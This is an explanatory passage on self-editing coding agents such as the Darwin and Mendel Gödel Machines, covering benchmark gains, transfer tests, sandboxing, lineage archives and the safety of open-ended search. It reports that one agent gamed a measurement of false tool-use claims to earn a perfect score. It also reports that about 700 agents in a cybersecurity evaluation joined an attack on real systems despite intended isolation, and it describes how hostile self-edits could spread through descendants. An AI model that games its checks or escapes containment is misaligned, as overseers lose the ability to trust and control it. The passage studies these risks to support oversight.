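The size of these differences is less certain. The full system averaged 40.7% over three Polyglot runs, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but its SWE-bench figure comes from a single run. That run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The versions in the third and fifth rows ran for the same number of cycles but cost about $10,000 each, so the comparison doesn't control for spending.

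The 38.0% on Polyglot also overestimates the best agent's general ability. The software had chosen that agent for its score on a small sample of tasks, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to be a lucky one. On the full benchmark, the agent solved 30.7% of the tasks, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent.

### Reading the edits

Each self-edit is a change to ordinary Python files, so a programmer can compare a child with its parent line by line. The changes that led to the best SWE-bench agent include these:

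| Part of the agent | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing a file | Shows the whole file | Can show a chosen range of lines |
| Changing a file | Overwrites the whole file | Replaces a passage, but only if it occurs exactly once |
| Checking a patch | Accepts the first attempt | Makes up to three attempts if a patch is empty or changes only tests |

With the second change, the tool returns an error and leaves the file unchanged if the passage occurs twice, so the agent can't accidentally edit the wrong place. The agent with this change had many successful descendants. Another agent, given a similar request for finer editing, built a more elaborate tool for changing individual lines and words. Zhang and colleagues use the pair to show that two versions of the same idea can perform very differently.

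Reading the code can also expose mistakes that the scores don't. The function that checks patches treats a file as a test if its path starts with `tests/` or `test_`, or ends with `_test.py`. Many Python projects keep tests inside their packages, in files such as `shop/tests/test_prices.py`, which match none of these rules. The function would therefore accept a patch that changes only this file, even though the parent agent wrote it to reject patches that change only tests.

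Finding such a mistake in one function takes a few minutes. The printed changes behind the best SWE-bench agent fill about 14 pages, including the tests that the agents wrote for their own tools. After 80 cycles, people could still read all of these changes, but Zhang and colleagues warn that continued self-editing could make the logic too complex to interpret.

The Python code also explains only part of what an agent does. It controls which tools the language model can use and when a task ends, but the model's output determines which commands are run. Two agents with identical code could act very differently if they called different models.

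### Do the gains carry over to new tasks?

A self-editing coding agent changes both the software it is asked to repair and its own code. In their survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) warn that successful repairs do not establish that the agent's changes to itself are improvements. To show that an agent has improved, researchers need to compare the old and new versions under the same conditions, on tasks that did not influence the changes. They should also report what became worse and what resources the changes used. Zhou and colleagues find that most evaluations still focus on individual task results.

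The 50.0% score on SWE-bench does not meet this standard. The same tasks were used to find the failures that prompted edits, to choose which agents became parents and to calculate the final score. The model that proposed improvements could also read the hidden tests for the failed task, whereas EvoTrias kept its evaluator private. Zhang and colleagues inspected the records and edits by hand and found no sign that the agents had stored answers.

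Their transfer tests are better evidence, because they froze the evolved agents and ran them in new settings:

| Agent evolved on | Tested on | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench, with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
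| Polyglot | Polyglot, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The agent evolved on SWE-bench did almost as well on Polyglot as the agent evolved on Polyglot itself, but the Polyglot agent gained only 4.5 points on SWE-bench. The last two rows show hardly any benefit, since a difference of about one point is roughly three of Polyglot's 225 exercises. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvements generalise across models, but the Polyglot results give that claim little support.

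In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) later tested transfer on harder tasks and changed the evidence that an agent receives before it edits itself. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, each edit responds to one failed task. The Mendel Gödel Machine can also show an agent its records from two different tasks, so that the agent can look for a weakness common to both. Or it can show the agent how another branch of the archive handled the same task.

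In the last method, which resembles crossover, the failing agent reads another agent's record, identifies what helped, and writes its own version instead of copying the code. Disabling this method reduced the final Polyglot score from 93.2% to 74.6%.

Liu and colleagues compared their system with HGM, another successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, which also considers the results of an agent's descendants when choosing parents. Both used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open model.

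| Tasks | Starting agent | HGM | Mendel Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, used during evolution | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| Polyglot, used during evolution | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro, new to agents evolved on Polyglot | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, new to the same agents | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |

HGM's agent gained 27 points on the tasks used during evolution but did slightly worse than the starting agent on SWE-bench Pro. The Mendel Gödel Machine's agent improved on both new sets of tasks, although by much less than on Polyglot. The tests used subsets of the benchmarks, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they made too few independent runs to know how much the results vary.

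The first row also shows how much an agent's score depends on its language model. Before any evolution, the 2026 starting agent solved 68.3% of its SWE-bench tasks, more than the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent solved after 80 cycles. The two groups used different subsets of the benchmark and different starting code, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

### A shell inside a container

A coding agent needs access to files and a shell, so a language as restricted as Tierra's would make it useless. The Darwin Gödel Machine therefore relies on limits outside the program for safety.

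Zhang and colleagues ran all the agents in isolated sandboxes with strict limits on time and resources. The agents had limited network access and could not modify the host. People monitored the agents' scores and code changes, and the researchers didn't use the evolved agents for real software development.

These limits have to be outside the agent's code, because the agent can edit everything inside it. For example, the shell tool's description states that the tool has no internet access, though it can install common packages from a local copy of a public software collection. If an edit deleted that sentence, the language model would lose the information, but the network should remain blocked. The request for improvements includes an instruction not to write endless loops, but an external time limit is needed to stop one that an agent writes anyway.

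Zhang and colleagues report no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents. They consider their experiments safe but say that larger versions might not be.

Liu and colleagues used a stricter arrangement. Their agents edited and tested themselves in containers with no network access, and could read the host's files but not write to them. Such an agent can't send e-mail, as GenProg's candidate repairs did, or install a package from outside. Read access is still a risk, because an agent could copy a password from a host file into its own code or logs. The safest design would expose only the files the task needs.

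Liu and colleagues call for a new safety review before anyone gives such an agent access to working systems, external services or writable storage outside its container. Isolation also needs testing in practice. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the research organisation METR, describes a cybersecurity evaluation, not an evolutionary experiment, in which OpenAI had meant to isolate some 1,200 agents from one another. It reports that about 700 of them joined an attack on the company Hugging Face's real systems in July 2026.

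### What a record of descent can catch

The archive stores each agent's code, parent and scores. Zhang and colleagues argue that this record helps people oversee the system. A reviewer who finds an unwanted behaviour can trace it to the edit that introduced it, and the researchers can return to an earlier agent.

But a record doesn't stop a dangerous agent from running. The evaluator has to run a child agent to find out whether it works. A person could read every edit first, but that would slow the search and they might still miss a flaw, so the container has to protect the host during that first run.

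Liu and colleagues warn that a mistaken or hostile self-edit can persist in an agent's descendants. Selection removes such an edit only if it lowers the score. Suppose an agent adds a function that saves passwords in a readable log. If no benchmark task checks the log, the edit doesn't lower the score, and a successful agent can pass it on to dozens of descendants. Deleting the first agent from the archive would not remove the function from its descendants.

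A family tree makes these descendants easy to find when agents inherit code only from their parents. The tree is less reliable for the Mendel Gödel Machine, because an agent can imitate a behaviour from another branch. The tree would still place the child under the agent that made the edit, so a reviewer tracing the behaviour would also need to know which records that agent had read.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the same evolutionary process could improve safety if the evaluator rewarded it. But when they tried to reduce agents' false claims to have used tools, one agent earned a perfect score by defeating the measurement instead of solving the problem.

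### Control and open-ended search

Five years before the Darwin Gödel Machine, *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) examined a broader difficulty with open-ended search, which is meant to keep producing new things instead of converging on one solution. Designers of such a search set up incentives and conditions that they hope will lead to something useful, but they don't specify the product directly, much as a research funder supports a field without knowing what it will discover.

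Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish between what the designers want, what the search rewards, and what the resulting agents pursue. Biological evolution rewarded survival and reproduction, yet it produced people who use birth control. A search can therefore produce agents that score well on what it rewards but pursue different aims from those of its designers.

Tighter control might reduce this risk, but it could also prevent the discoveries that make the search worthwhile. Ecoffet and colleagues compare two imaginary societies trying to develop a technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and share everything, including discoveries that could help people build weapons. In the other, a central agency decides what they study and restricts what they share, which would probably slow progress. It isn't clear how to get most of the benefit with little of the risk.

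The evidence from nature is mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes in about 30 generations, so people can sometimes reshape what evolution has made. But the cane toads that people released in Australia to control pests caused great ecological damage and failed to control the pests. Ecoffet and colleagues make few firm recommendations because they think the evidence is too limited to show whether designers can resolve the conflict between creativity and control.

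*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) warns that rules suited to an early stage of a search may stop working as the system changes, so people would have to keep updating them. For example, a reviewer of the Darwin Gödel Machine might start by checking an agent with two simple tools and later have to check one that makes several attempts and uses another model to choose between them.

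The argument applies only partly to the Darwin Gödel Machine as built. Its archive encourages variety, but a fixed benchmark still defines success, and the agents can't alter how the software chooses parents. Zhang and colleagues propose that in future versions the tasks could evolve along with the agents, and the agents could edit the search procedure or retrain their own language models. Each of these changes would give the search more freedom and leave people fewer fixed parts to check. Retraining would also put some of the agents' changes into the model's parameters, where a reviewer couldn't read them as Python.

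Ecoffet and colleagues suggest a way to measure how predictable such a search is. Researchers would copy a partly finished run several times, continue each copy with different random choices and compare the results. If all the copies developed similar tools, a review of one run would help people anticipate the next. The experiment would be expensive on SWE-bench, where testing one agent on 60 tasks cost Zhang and colleagues about $350, compared with about $5 for 60 tasks on Polyglot.
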